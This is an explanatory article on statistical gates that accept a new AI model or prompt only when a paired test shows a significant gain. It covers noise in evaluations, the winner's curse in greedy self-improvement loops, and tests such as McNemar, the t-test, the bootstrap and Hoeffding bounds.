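# Replacing a Model Only on Significant Evidence: How to Keep Chance Improvements Out of Repeated Model Selection

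## What does it mean to accept a new model only when a test favours it?

People and programs often improve a computer system by changing a working model, scoring the new version on a set of examples, and keeping it if it scores higher. The scores are noisy, so a version that is no better will sometimes score higher by luck. A statistical acceptance rule guards against this by replacing the current model only when the new version's lead is larger than luck alone would often produce. Such rules use hypothesis tests, which date from the 1920s and 1930s. Machine-learning researchers have long used these tests to compare classifiers, and since 2025 several groups have built them into AI agents that rewrite their own instructions.

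### The loop and its parts

The version in use is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) divide the improvement loop into a solver, which carries out tasks, a proposer, which generates candidates, and a gate, which is the rule for deciding whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. Before that decision, the incumbent and candidate are both tested on a validation set, a collection of examples kept apart from the training data. If the candidate is accepted, it becomes the incumbent and the next proposal builds on it; otherwise, the incumbent stays.

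Editing a prompt is a common case. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, had a small language model with fixed weights solve grade-school mathematics problems under a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every question. In each round, a second language model proposed one edit to those instructions, such as adding a sentence or merging two. Most such loops use a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on the validation set. The validation set here had 40 problems, so a greedy gate would accept an edit that produced just one more correct answer.

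The same logic applies to larger changes. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gates edits to an agent's "skill document", a file that holds its workflow and its rules for using tools. The candidate could also be a retrained medical classifier. A gate needs only the scores of both versions on the same examples, so the calculation is the same however the candidate was produced.

### Why the validation score differs from the true score

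The quantity of interest is a model's true score, the average it would get over all the tasks it is meant for and over repeated executions. Gao and colleagues write it as J(θ) = E[u(X, S(X, Ω))], where θ is the solver, X a task drawn at random from the tasks of interest, Ω the randomness in a single execution, S the resulting output, and u its score between 0 and 1. A validation score usually comes from one execution on each of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, so it can differ from the true score because of which tasks were drawn or because of randomness in the executions. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a candidate whose true score is no higher than the incumbent's, and it is harmful if the candidate's true score is lower.

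One source of chance variation is the finite sample of questions. If a model's true score is 70%, the number it gets right on 100 randomly drawn questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so a result of 66 or 74 would be unsurprising. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. The second model is not reliably better, even if both models always give the same answer to the same question. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, measured on these particular questions, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is almost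 always what matters for a gate, because users will ask questions that are not in the validation set.

The other source is run-to-run noise, which means that an unchanged system scores differently when it runs again. This noise is large for AI agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. One agent solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

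These figures come from 500 tasks. If tasks vary independently, the noise on a validation set of 100 would be a little over twice as large, making a gain of two or three points on a single run almost uninformative. Repeating the runs helps, but halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of the ten-run data that found it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Wang shows that the total variance of a score is the data variance plus the variance from repeated answers, and averaging over runs reduces only the variance from repeated answers. Still, in most of Wang's comparisons between pairs of language models, the noise from repeated answers was larger than the data noise, so averaging is often worthwhile.

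### Seventy against seventy-four

Suppose the validation set has 100 questions. The incumbent gets 70 right and the candidate 74. A greedy gate accepts. The picture looks less clear once the answers are laid side by side:

| | Incumbent right | Incumbent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 64 | 10 |
| Candidate wrong | 6 | 20 |

On 84 questions the two versions did equally well, and those questions do not help to tell them apart. The evidence lies in the other 16, the discordant pairs: 10 wins, which only the candidate got right, and 6 losses, which only the incumbent got right. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 16 would be as likely to be a win as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Sixteen tosses can fall in 65,536 ways, and 14,893 of these contain ten or more heads. The probability of ten or more wins is therefore 0.227. Between two equally good versions, a record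 at least this favourable to the candidate would turn up in more than one comparison in five. (This is one test among several that would suit the data.)

The null hypothesis is that the candidate's true score is no higher than the incumbent's, and the gate rejects it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The hypothesis is one-sided because the gate should keep the incumbent whether the candidate is worse or merely equal. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the observed one, if the null hypothesis held and the two versions were exactly equal. In the example it is 0.227.

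The significance level, alpha, is the cut-off for the p-value. Whoever runs the gate fixes it before seeing the data, often at 0.05. The candidate with 10 wins and 6 losses fails at that level, and so would one with 11 wins and 5 losses, whose p-value is 0.105. One with 12 wins and 4 losses would pass, with a p-value of 0.038. To pass on the same 16 discordant pairs, the candidate would have needed 78 right answers against the incumbent's 70.

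Accepting a candidate that is no better is a Type I error, and alpha caps its probability in any one test. Rejecting a candidate that is better is a Type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error, and it can be calculated only for a stated size of improvement. Suppose the candidate's four-point lead is real, and in the long run it would win 10 of every 16 questions on which the versions differ. With 16 discordant pairs, it would reach the required 12 wins only about 22% of the time, so it would fail the test in almost four cases out of five despite being four points better.

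Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation, not only the null hypothesis, including assumptions about how people collected the data and which results they chose to report. The assumption that questions are independent often fails. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, compares classifiers on 20,343 one-second stretches of video of laboratory mice. These came from 176 combinations of clip and mouse, and neighbouring seconds were strongly correlated, so Williams averaged within each combination and counted 176 observations. Treating all 20,343 stretches as independent would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

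### The same rule as a lower confidence bound

Some gates use a lower confidence bound instead of a p-value. The bound is computed from the data so that, over many repetitions, it falls below the true difference a stated share of the time, such as 95%. The gate accepts the new model if the bound is above zero.

In the example, the observed difference is 4 points. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n, where w is the number of wins, l the number of losses and n the number of questions. This comes to 3.98 points. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, the 95% lower bound is 4 − 1.645 × 3.98, or about −2.5 points. The incumbent stays because this bound is below zero.

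This is the one-sided test in another form. If the difference minus 1.645 standard errors exceeds zero, then the difference divided by its standard error exceeds 1.645, and vice versa. The second condition is the bell-curve test at alpha = 0.05. The equivalence also holds without the bell-curve approximation because, as Greenland and colleagues explain, a confidence interval is the range of values that the corresponding test would not reject. Using exact coin-flip probabilities, the lower bound for the candidate's long-run share of wins is 0.39 when it has won 10 of 16, and 0.52 when it has won 12. Only the second exceeds the break-even share of 0.5, which agrees with the p-values. Wang and colleagues accordingly give both interpretations of alpha for their gate. The two forms can disagree near the threshold if one uses the approximation and the other the exact count, so a gate should use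 one method throughout.

The bound also shows how large a loss the data still allow, and it is easy to adapt to a stricter requirement. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires a minimum worthwhile gain, fixed in advance, whereas the requirement in a plain test is any gain above zero.

### What "95% confidence" does and does not mean

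When a gate tests at alpha = 0.05, it will in the long run accept at most 5% of the candidates that are no better than the current model. This does not mean that a candidate that passes is better with 95% probability, which is a very common misreading. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace the long-run interpretation to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who framed testing as a rule of behaviour with a known error rate and made no claim about any single result. A gate in an automated loop is close to what they had in mind. Any particular candidate it accepts either is better or is not, and if it is not, the chance that the decision was wrong is 100%, as Greenland and colleagues put it.

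The same holds for the lower bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* describes the error as confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards. Beforehand, the method has a 95% chance of producing a bound below the true difference, but under the theory that probability does not apply to the particular bound obtained.

Experience does little to prevent these mistakes. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, doctors and statisticians. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and about 2% recognised that all six were false.

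Calculating the probability that this candidate is better requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible different outcomes were before the test. Williams recommends this Bayesian approach for comparing models. If every long-run share of wins was equally plausible beforehand, 10 wins and 6 losses give a probability of about 83% that the candidate is better. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to having already seen 20 wins and 20 losses, lowers that to about 70%. Neither probability can be calculated from the p-value of 0.227 alone, and the right prior depends on the proposer's record.

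The share of accepted candidates that are better depends on how often the proposer finds real gains and on the gate's power to detect them, so it can be below 95% even when each test uses a 95% level. If a proposer submits 100 candidates and none is an improvement, the gate will accept up to five on average, and all of them will be false acceptances. The 95% level applies to each comparison separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance grows as a run goes on.

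A failed test is just as easy to misread. The candidate with 10 wins and 6 losses failed, yet the data fit a true loss of two points and a true gain of ten about equally well. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two trials that both observe a difference of exactly 3, one with a standard error of 2 and the other of 1. The two-sided p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, so only the more precise trial reaches significance. A gate that keeps the incumbent has therefore only applied its default, and it would be wrong to log the result as "no difference". Reporting the confidence bound can help prevent this mistake. In an Australian study that Lytsy and colleagues include, 39% of students took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw the result as a confidence interval.

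### What no such test covers

A test compares average scores on tasks like those in the validation set. If the set contains only arithmetic, an edit that ruins the model's answers about history can pass at any confidence level. ZayxShawn concedes that the gate also "cannot certify improvements the dev set cannot see", where the dev set is the validation set. Even within the set, an average can hide what a candidate gets worse at. The candidate with 74 right answers gets six questions wrong that the incumbent got right, and if those six all concern drug doses, a net gain of four hardly makes up for them.

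The score itself may be wrong. Lonkar distinguishes the difference measured by the working evaluator from the difference that a trusted reference procedure would measure, and calls the gap between them the evaluator's discrepancy. For example, if an automatic grader favours long answers, a candidate that has only become wordier will score higher. Its measured gain is the true gain plus the grader's bias, and a larger validation set only estimates that sum more precisely. Lonkar proposes scoring a fresh sample with both the evaluator and the reference for every new candidate, because each edit may change the style of the output and therefore the bias. The guarantee is then only as good as the reference.

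The score leaves out some qualities, such as how fast a candidate is, how much it costs to run, and whether it uses only the tools it has permission to use. Lonkar checks permissions and resource limits separately and rejects a candidate that fails either check, however much its accuracy improves. An accepted candidate is then released to a small share of real use first. This limits the damage from failures that appear only in operation, but restoring the old version does not undo actions the agent has already taken in the outside world.

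## What goes wrong if every higher score is accepted?

In the running example, the greedy gate accepts the candidate with 74 right answers. It would often also accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If two equally good versions again differ on 16 of the 100 questions, they tie at 8 wins each about 20% of the time, and the incumbent stays. Each version scores higher in half of the remaining cases, so the gate accepts the candidate about 40% of the time. The apparent gain in those cases averages 3.9 points.

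A larger validation set does not lower this rate. With 10,000 questions and 1,600 disagreements, exact ties are rare, so an equally good candidate scores higher about 49% of the time. The larger set does reduce the size of the possible mistake. The standard error of the difference falls from 4 points to 0.4, so a candidate that is several points worse has almost no chance of being accepted.

### The luckiest of twenty

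Many loops produce several candidates in each round and consider only the best scorer. Suppose a round has 20 candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 4 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scorer will appear to beat the incumbent by about 7 points, even though its true gain is zero.

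This selection effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most. Smith and Winkler described it for decision analysis in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average. A measured gain is the true gain plus an error, so picking the candidate with the largest measured gain favours candidates with large positive errors. On new questions the true gain remains, but the error is new and averages zero, so the measured gain shrinks on average.

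How much the top scorer's lead shrinks on fresh questions depends on how much the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected shrinkage as (1 − h²) × σ × κ. Here σ² = s² + e², where s is the spread of the candidates' true effects and e is the spread of their separate errors. The fraction h² = s²/σ² is the share of the variation that is real, and κ is the average maximum of one draw per candidate from a standard normal distribution. With s = 2, e = 4 and 20 candidates, the top scorer leads the average candidate by 8.3 points, and only a fifth of that lead, 1.7 points, is real.

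The candidates' measured gains are not fully independent, because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on these questions, every candidate looks better. In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate. At 50%, the luckiest of 20 equally good candidates would show a gain of about 5 points on average, instead of the 7 expected under independence.

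Accepting only higher scores is a form of selection even when each round has just one candidate. A candidate that is 4 points worse than the current model needs an error of more than 4 points in its favor to be accepted, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors, or about 6 points, so the log shows an average gain of about 2 points.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small language models of the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions, and checked the results on 600 separate questions. In pre-registered runs, the final validation score exceeded accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the validation set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. They found the same pattern in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer. With 16 validation items, its validation score rose 38.8 points on a question-classification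 task where the real gain was 19.2. On grade-school mathematics, the validation score rose 6.2 points although the program had really become 0.9 points worse.

A configuration can also win because of a lucky run rather than lucky questions, and re-running it can reveal this. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of self-improving detectors for faked medical images, obtained its best single result, 87.0, from a configuration that scored 76.5 and 74.5 in two further runs. The average of all three, 79.3, was no better than a control that learned nothing. Even that average is biased upward, because it includes the run that drew attention to the configuration.

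### How errors build up

Once a lucky candidate has become the incumbent, its luck can affect every later comparison. The effect depends on whether the loop keeps the incumbent's old score or scores it again.

Suppose scores vary from run to run, all versions are equally good, and each score has an independent error of 2.8 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4. If the loop keeps the incumbent's recorded score, each candidate must beat the best score so far. The first candidate has a 1/2 chance of being accepted, the second 1/3, and so on, because each of the scores so far is equally likely to be the highest. Over 20 rounds, these chances add up to about 2.6 expected false acceptances. By then the recorded score is about 5 points above the incumbent's true score, and a candidate that is truly 4 points better would beat it only about a third of the time.

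If the loop scores the incumbent again in each round, the score to beat falls back to the incumbent's true score on average, and the same candidate is accepted more than three-quarters of the time. However, each round then needs a second evaluation, and there are more false acceptances. Equally good candidates are now accepted at the full 40% rate, about 8 times in 20 rounds. Scoring again also doesn't correct for luck in the choice of questions, which only new questions can do.

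Hu and Tang call the effect of an inflated bar "lock-in". In their loops, which reused the same questions, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points with 16 items. Their model for fresh questions predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points. An inflated bar would produce the smaller figure, because part of a candidate's luck only offsets the incumbent's. However, the comparison does not isolate the cause, and drawing new questions in every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three seeds.

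Accepting a harmful change also damages later rounds, because later proposals build on it. Suppose every proposal makes the system 1 point worse, the loop draws new questions each round, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points. The greedy gate accepts about 40% of these proposals. After 20 rounds, the true score has fallen by about 8 points, while the logged gains add up to about 23. Much worse proposals do less harm on average because they rarely pass. The expected loss per round is greatest for proposals about 3 points worse, which pass 23% of the time.

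Proposed changes often make things worse. In Hu and Tang's fully audited runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. On average, later rewrites lost between 0.2 and 13.5 points.

### A loop with no real gain to find

ZayxShawn tested the greedy gate under conditions where it should do worst. The agents were three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and no large improvement to their prompts was available. The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, so scores on the 40 validation problems varied from run to run. ZayxShawn audited each accepted change on 120 other problems and labelled it false if accuracy on those problems did not rise.

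| Agent | Changes accepted per run | Labelled false | Change in audited accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 ± 3.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 ± 7.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

These figures are averages over three seeds, and the ± values are standard deviations between seeds. The statistical gates in the same experiment, including ZayxShawn's, accepted fewer than one change per run.

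The gap in the number of acceptances is too large to be due to chance across three seeds. The loss of accuracy is less certain. For the smallest agent, a t-test on three runs with that average and spread gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the spread is more than twice the average loss. The largest agent lost no accuracy, even though the audit labelled all its accepted changes false.

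The audit is noisy too. If two versions disagree on 16% of problems, as in the running example, a comparison on 120 problems has a standard error of about 3.7 points. An edit with a real gain of 1 point would then be labeled "false" more than 40% of the time. The label also covers edits that changed nothing, which may account for much of the 100% for the largest agent. The audit ran at temperature 0, so it could also miss an edit that helps only when the model samples its answers. The percentages are therefore rough, but no plausible correction would reclassify most of these changes as real improvements.

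Hu and Tang found the same decline in their exploratory runs on sorting bank customers' questions, but not in their pre-registered runs. In the pre-registered runs, greedy loops with 16 validation items ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of eight runs lost accuracy. Validation scores in those runs rose by 12.5 points. Greedy acceptance thus reliably produces needless changes and inflated reported scores, but it risks a real decline only in some systems.

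### Seven hundred changes under a plain rule

The best-known success of greedy acceptance is autoresearch, a 630-line program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, and checks its validation loss, a measure of prediction error. The agent does not test whether a change in the loss is statistically significant. According to VentureBeat, it keeps the edit if the loss falls and otherwise reverts it.

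Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes to code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. About 20 of them also improved larger models, and together these cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Luck is a poor explanation for this. If none of the 700 changes had any real effect, and each had to beat the best loss so far, about six would have been accepted by chance, according to the record-setting arithmetic above, and fewer if many were harmful. Several of the improvements also corrected identifiable defects. In *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, Schmid lists a missing scaling factor that left the model's attention too diffuse, a set of embeddings with no regularization, and poor optimizer settings. He reports that all the improvements carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer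 one, but notes that this was not a controlled study. The 11% is for the whole set of accepted changes, so a few of them could still be useless.

The loop did accept some noise. In one overnight session, the agent kept a change of random seed from 42 to 137, which does not improve the training method, and the new seed did not help in another session. Other gains also failed to replicate between sessions, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, which quotes Karpathy's comment, "These things are fragile." The trial on larger models separated the 20 from the rest. Karpathy expects AI laboratories to work the same way, and Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, quotes his plan to "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Under such a plan, passing the greedy gate only puts a change on a shortlist, and whether it stays depends on later trials.

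### When greedy acceptance is tolerable

The smaller the gains from real improvements, the less noise a greedy loop can tolerate. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, measured both for a model of 163 million parameters. Six of the changes he tried to the training method lowered the loss, by between 0.013 and 0.09. He then retrained the original model with two other random seeds, changing nothing else, and the loss was 0.018 and 0.038 lower than in the original run. A greedy gate would have accepted both retrained models. Both reductions were also larger than the 0.014 he got from gradient clipping, a standard technique.

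The standard deviation across the three seeds was about 0.015, or 0.019 with the usual correction for small samples, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.027. A gain of 0.014 is about half of that and is almost no evidence of a real improvement. The gain of 0.09 from a better learning-rate schedule is more than three times the standard error, and a greedy gate would be unlikely to err by accepting it. Thomas stresses that three runs give only a crude estimate of the noise. He also found that most of the variation came from the model's random starting weights. When he fixed them, the standard deviation fell to about 0.009, so giving the candidate and incumbent the same starting weights makes a greedy comparison safer without extra compute.

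Noise can be much lower in other set-ups. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which AI agents tried to train a model of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. A record counted only if the average loss over eight training runs was below 3.27859, a result that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs, less than a tenth of what Thomas found. A gain of 0.014 would be obvious there. Because noise varies this much between set-ups, each loop needs its own measurement of it.

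Gains also tend to shrink as a loop goes on, so a rule that works at the start may fail later. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments on image classifiers and kept each change that beat the current best. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the first accepted change brought 21.4 of the 26.9 points gained in total, an improvement large enough to recognize without a test. In a later stretch of 29 experiments, the agent accepted six changes with an average gain of 0.17 points. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images alone. Safdar and Saadeldin ran each experiment once and do not know how much the results vary between runs, so some of the six gains may be luck.

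*Rehearse* (2026) found a similar decline in the logs of AutoSOTA, another system in which agents propose changes. The share of changes that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward, and the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A success rate of 43% is close to what candidates only as good as the current version would achieve by chance, but we cannot tell from the logs alone how many of the late gains were real.

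A run can still improve overall despite false acceptances if real gains outweigh them. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a greedy rule made false acceptances but ended with an average gain as high as the study's own stricter gate did. Hu and Tang likewise found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

A loop can also remove its earlier mistakes. The most successful agents in Prime Intellect's experiment repeated borderline results on three seeds and used eight runs only when their own noise estimate justified it. After adding a change, they retested the earlier ones and dropped those that no longer helped. One agent deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a newer change had made them useless. Safdar and Saadeldin's loop had no such routine, and it carried settings from CIFAR-10 over to a larger model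 and a harder set of images. Removing one form of regularization had raised the score by 0.46 points on the small task but lowered it by 0.60 points on the larger one. The agent looked for such reversals only after a person told it to tune the settings again.

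## How is one candidate tested against the current model?

Giving both models the same questions can remove much of the noise before the gate runs any test. If the incumbent in the running example had scored 70 on one set of 100 questions and the candidate 74 on another, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100), or 6.3 points. On shared questions, the standard error is 4.0 points. With separate sets, each model would need about 250 questions to reach 4.0 points.

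Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If A and B are the two models' scores on a question, the variance of their difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right, and this lowers the variance of the difference. In the example, the correlation is 0.61. With separate sets, one model may be given easier questions by chance.

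Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two models that each solve about half. The standard error of the difference is 6 points unpaired and 4 points paired, and it falls to 1 or 2 points if each model answers every problem many times and the gate compares the averages. The smallest difference that is significant at the two-sided 5% level drops from 11 points unpaired to 8 paired, and to between 2 and 4 with repeated answers. Wang's rule of thumb for planning is that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. For a 70% score on 100 questions, that is 4.6 points, close to the 4.0 in the example.

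Grouped questions, such as five about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore includes a term for the covariance within each group. If the 100 questions came from 20 passages and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 4.0 to 5.3 points.

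### Counting wins and losses

McNemar's test, from 1947, is the standard paired test for answers that are either right or wrong. Its exact form is the coin-toss calculation from the running example. If the candidate wins w of the m discordant pairs, the p-value is the probability of w or more heads in m fair tosses. The table shows how many wins a candidate needs for several values of m.

| Discordant pairs | Wins needed at 5% | Net lead in questions | p-value at that point |
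|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 32 | 14 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 59 | 18 | 0.044 |

No candidate can pass with fewer than five discordant pairs. The required lead grows roughly with the square root of the number of discordant pairs, so a candidate that changes few answers can pass with a smaller lead than one that changes many. Because wins come in whole numbers, the actual error rate is often well below 5%. The p-values are valid only if the operator fixes the number of questions in advance, because checking results repeatedly as they come in makes a lucky pass more likely.

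Many programs instead use an approximation, which Williams gives as (|w − l| − 1)²/(w + l). This statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and this approximation above. The chi-squared test is two-sided, but a gate only needs to test whether the candidate is better. For 12 wins and 4 losses, the two-sided p-value of 0.08 can therefore be halved to 0.04, which passes at the 5% level.

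Some systems skip the probability calculation and require a fixed number of wins. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving science agents, describes a guard that accepts a change only if it improves at least m validation episodes and worsens at most v. Suppose a useless change affects two episodes, and each has a 10% chance of improving by luck and a 10% chance of getting worse. The greedy gate accepts the change 17% of the time, while a guard with m = 2 and v = 1 accepts it 1% of the time. With 20 such episodes, the same guard would accept it about 25% of the time, because two lucky wins are then much more likely. A fixed count suits only the set size it was chosen for, whereas the binomial test adjusts its threshold automatically.

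### Graded scores

Many scores are graded, such as an essay mark or the share of unit tests that a program passes. For these, the gate uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. It assumes that the questions are independent and that the average difference has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The second assumption is usually safe with a hundred questions or more, unless a few very large differences dominate. In the running example, t is 1.0 and the one-sided p-value is 0.16, compared with 0.227 from the exact test. The candidate would need 12 wins out of 16 to pass at the 5% level under either test.

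A permutation test repeatedly flips the sign of each difference at random and counts how often the average is at least as high as the observed one. For right-or-wrong answers, this reproduces the exact McNemar test because each flip is a coin toss. The permutation test assumes that if the candidate were no better, swapping the two models' labels on any question would not change the probability of any result. This assumption is stronger than equal averages, since a candidate that gains a little on most questions and loses a lot on a few can violate it while having the same average as the current model.

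The bootstrap treats the validation set as if it were the whole population. It draws n differences from the set with replacement, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. A simple version accepts the candidate if at least 95% of the averages are above zero. The bootstrap also works for measures that can only be computed on a whole set, such as the area under the ROC curve, which describes how well a medical classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Williams also describes the DeLong test, which is designed for that measure. With little data, the simple version can accept candidates far too easily. If a candidate has 3 wins and no losses on 100 questions, only 4.8% of the resampled averages are zero and none is negative, so it passes, even though the exact test gives p = 0.125.

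### The price of assuming little

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, does not assume any particular distribution. If the differences are independent and lie between −1 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its true value by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = √(2 ln 20/n). With 100 questions, the candidate must lead by 24.5 percentage points.

The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the sample variance of the differences, s². For the same range, the required lead is √(2s² ln(2/α)/n) + 14 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)). The first term is small when the models mostly agree. The second allows for error in estimating the variance from the data, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The table shows the lead each method requires, in points, when the models disagree on 16% of the questions.

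| Questions | t-test | Exact McNemar | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

In the running example, no candidate could pass under either bound. Even a candidate that won all 16 discordant pairs would lead by only 16 points, which is less than either bound requires, although a candidate exactly as good as the current model would win all 16 only once in 65,536 times. Hoeffding's bound must hold in the worst case, when the models disagree on every question. It is loose even then, because a bell-curve test would require a lead of about 16 points.

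There is little reason to use these bounds for right-or-wrong answers, because the exact binomial test also requires only that the questions be independent, and its thresholds are far lower. The bounds make more sense for graded scores with an unknown and possibly lopsided distribution, when thousands of questions are available and someone needs a guarantee that holds at any sample size.

### More questions or more runs

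All these tests treat the questions as the only source of chance, but when the candidate is a change to a training method, the training run is another source. Williams distinguishes comparing two finished predictors, where only the test questions vary, from comparing two learning algorithms, where the training data also vary. Accepting a new learning rate because one network scored well means drawing a conclusion about learning algorithms from evidence about finished predictors.

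*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares sampling error with the variation between training runs. Its experiments repeated a fine-tuning recipe and changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the trained component and the order of the data. With 1,000 test items, the sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. If the two are independent, the total is about ±7.6 points. Unlimited test items would reduce that only to ±6.8, while averaging the scores of four training runs on the original 1,000 items would reduce it to ±4.8.

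The spread can be much wider. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained computer-using agents by reinforcement learning and found that their success at locating the right place to click ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 across seeds. An earlier draft had concluded from four failed attempts that training could not fix this skill, so researchers can also miss a real improvement if they do too few runs. The paper combines the variation between runs with gains of the size that other studies report, and estimates that a single-run comparison would get the direction of the change right only slightly more than half the time.

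More questions do help when training runs differ only in which questions they happen to get right. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), an image classifier averaged 94.42% accuracy across runs with different random seeds, and lucky runs passed 95%. But a run's advantage on the test set barely correlated with its advantage on unseen images. The networks were about equally good, and a larger test set would have shown this. To find out whether runs differ in quality, a developer can train the current model several times and score every run on two separate halves of the questions. If the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other, the runs really differ, and the gate needs more runs.

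Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of data, initial weights and hyperparameters each markedly affected results. They recommend varying as many of these as possible between runs. Doing so came closer to the ideal of repeating the whole tuning process for every run, and used one fifty-first of the computation.

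The candidate and the incumbent can still share a seed within each pair of runs, just as they share questions. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learned government policy either could or could not pay a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the results with and without this option had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. If both versions have equal variance, pairing gives the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many unpaired runs, where ρ is the correlation, or ten times as many when ρ is 0.9. Under one training objective, the option's estimated effect on the Gini coefficient for wealth was −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with paired seeds and −0.097 to 0.018 without pairing.

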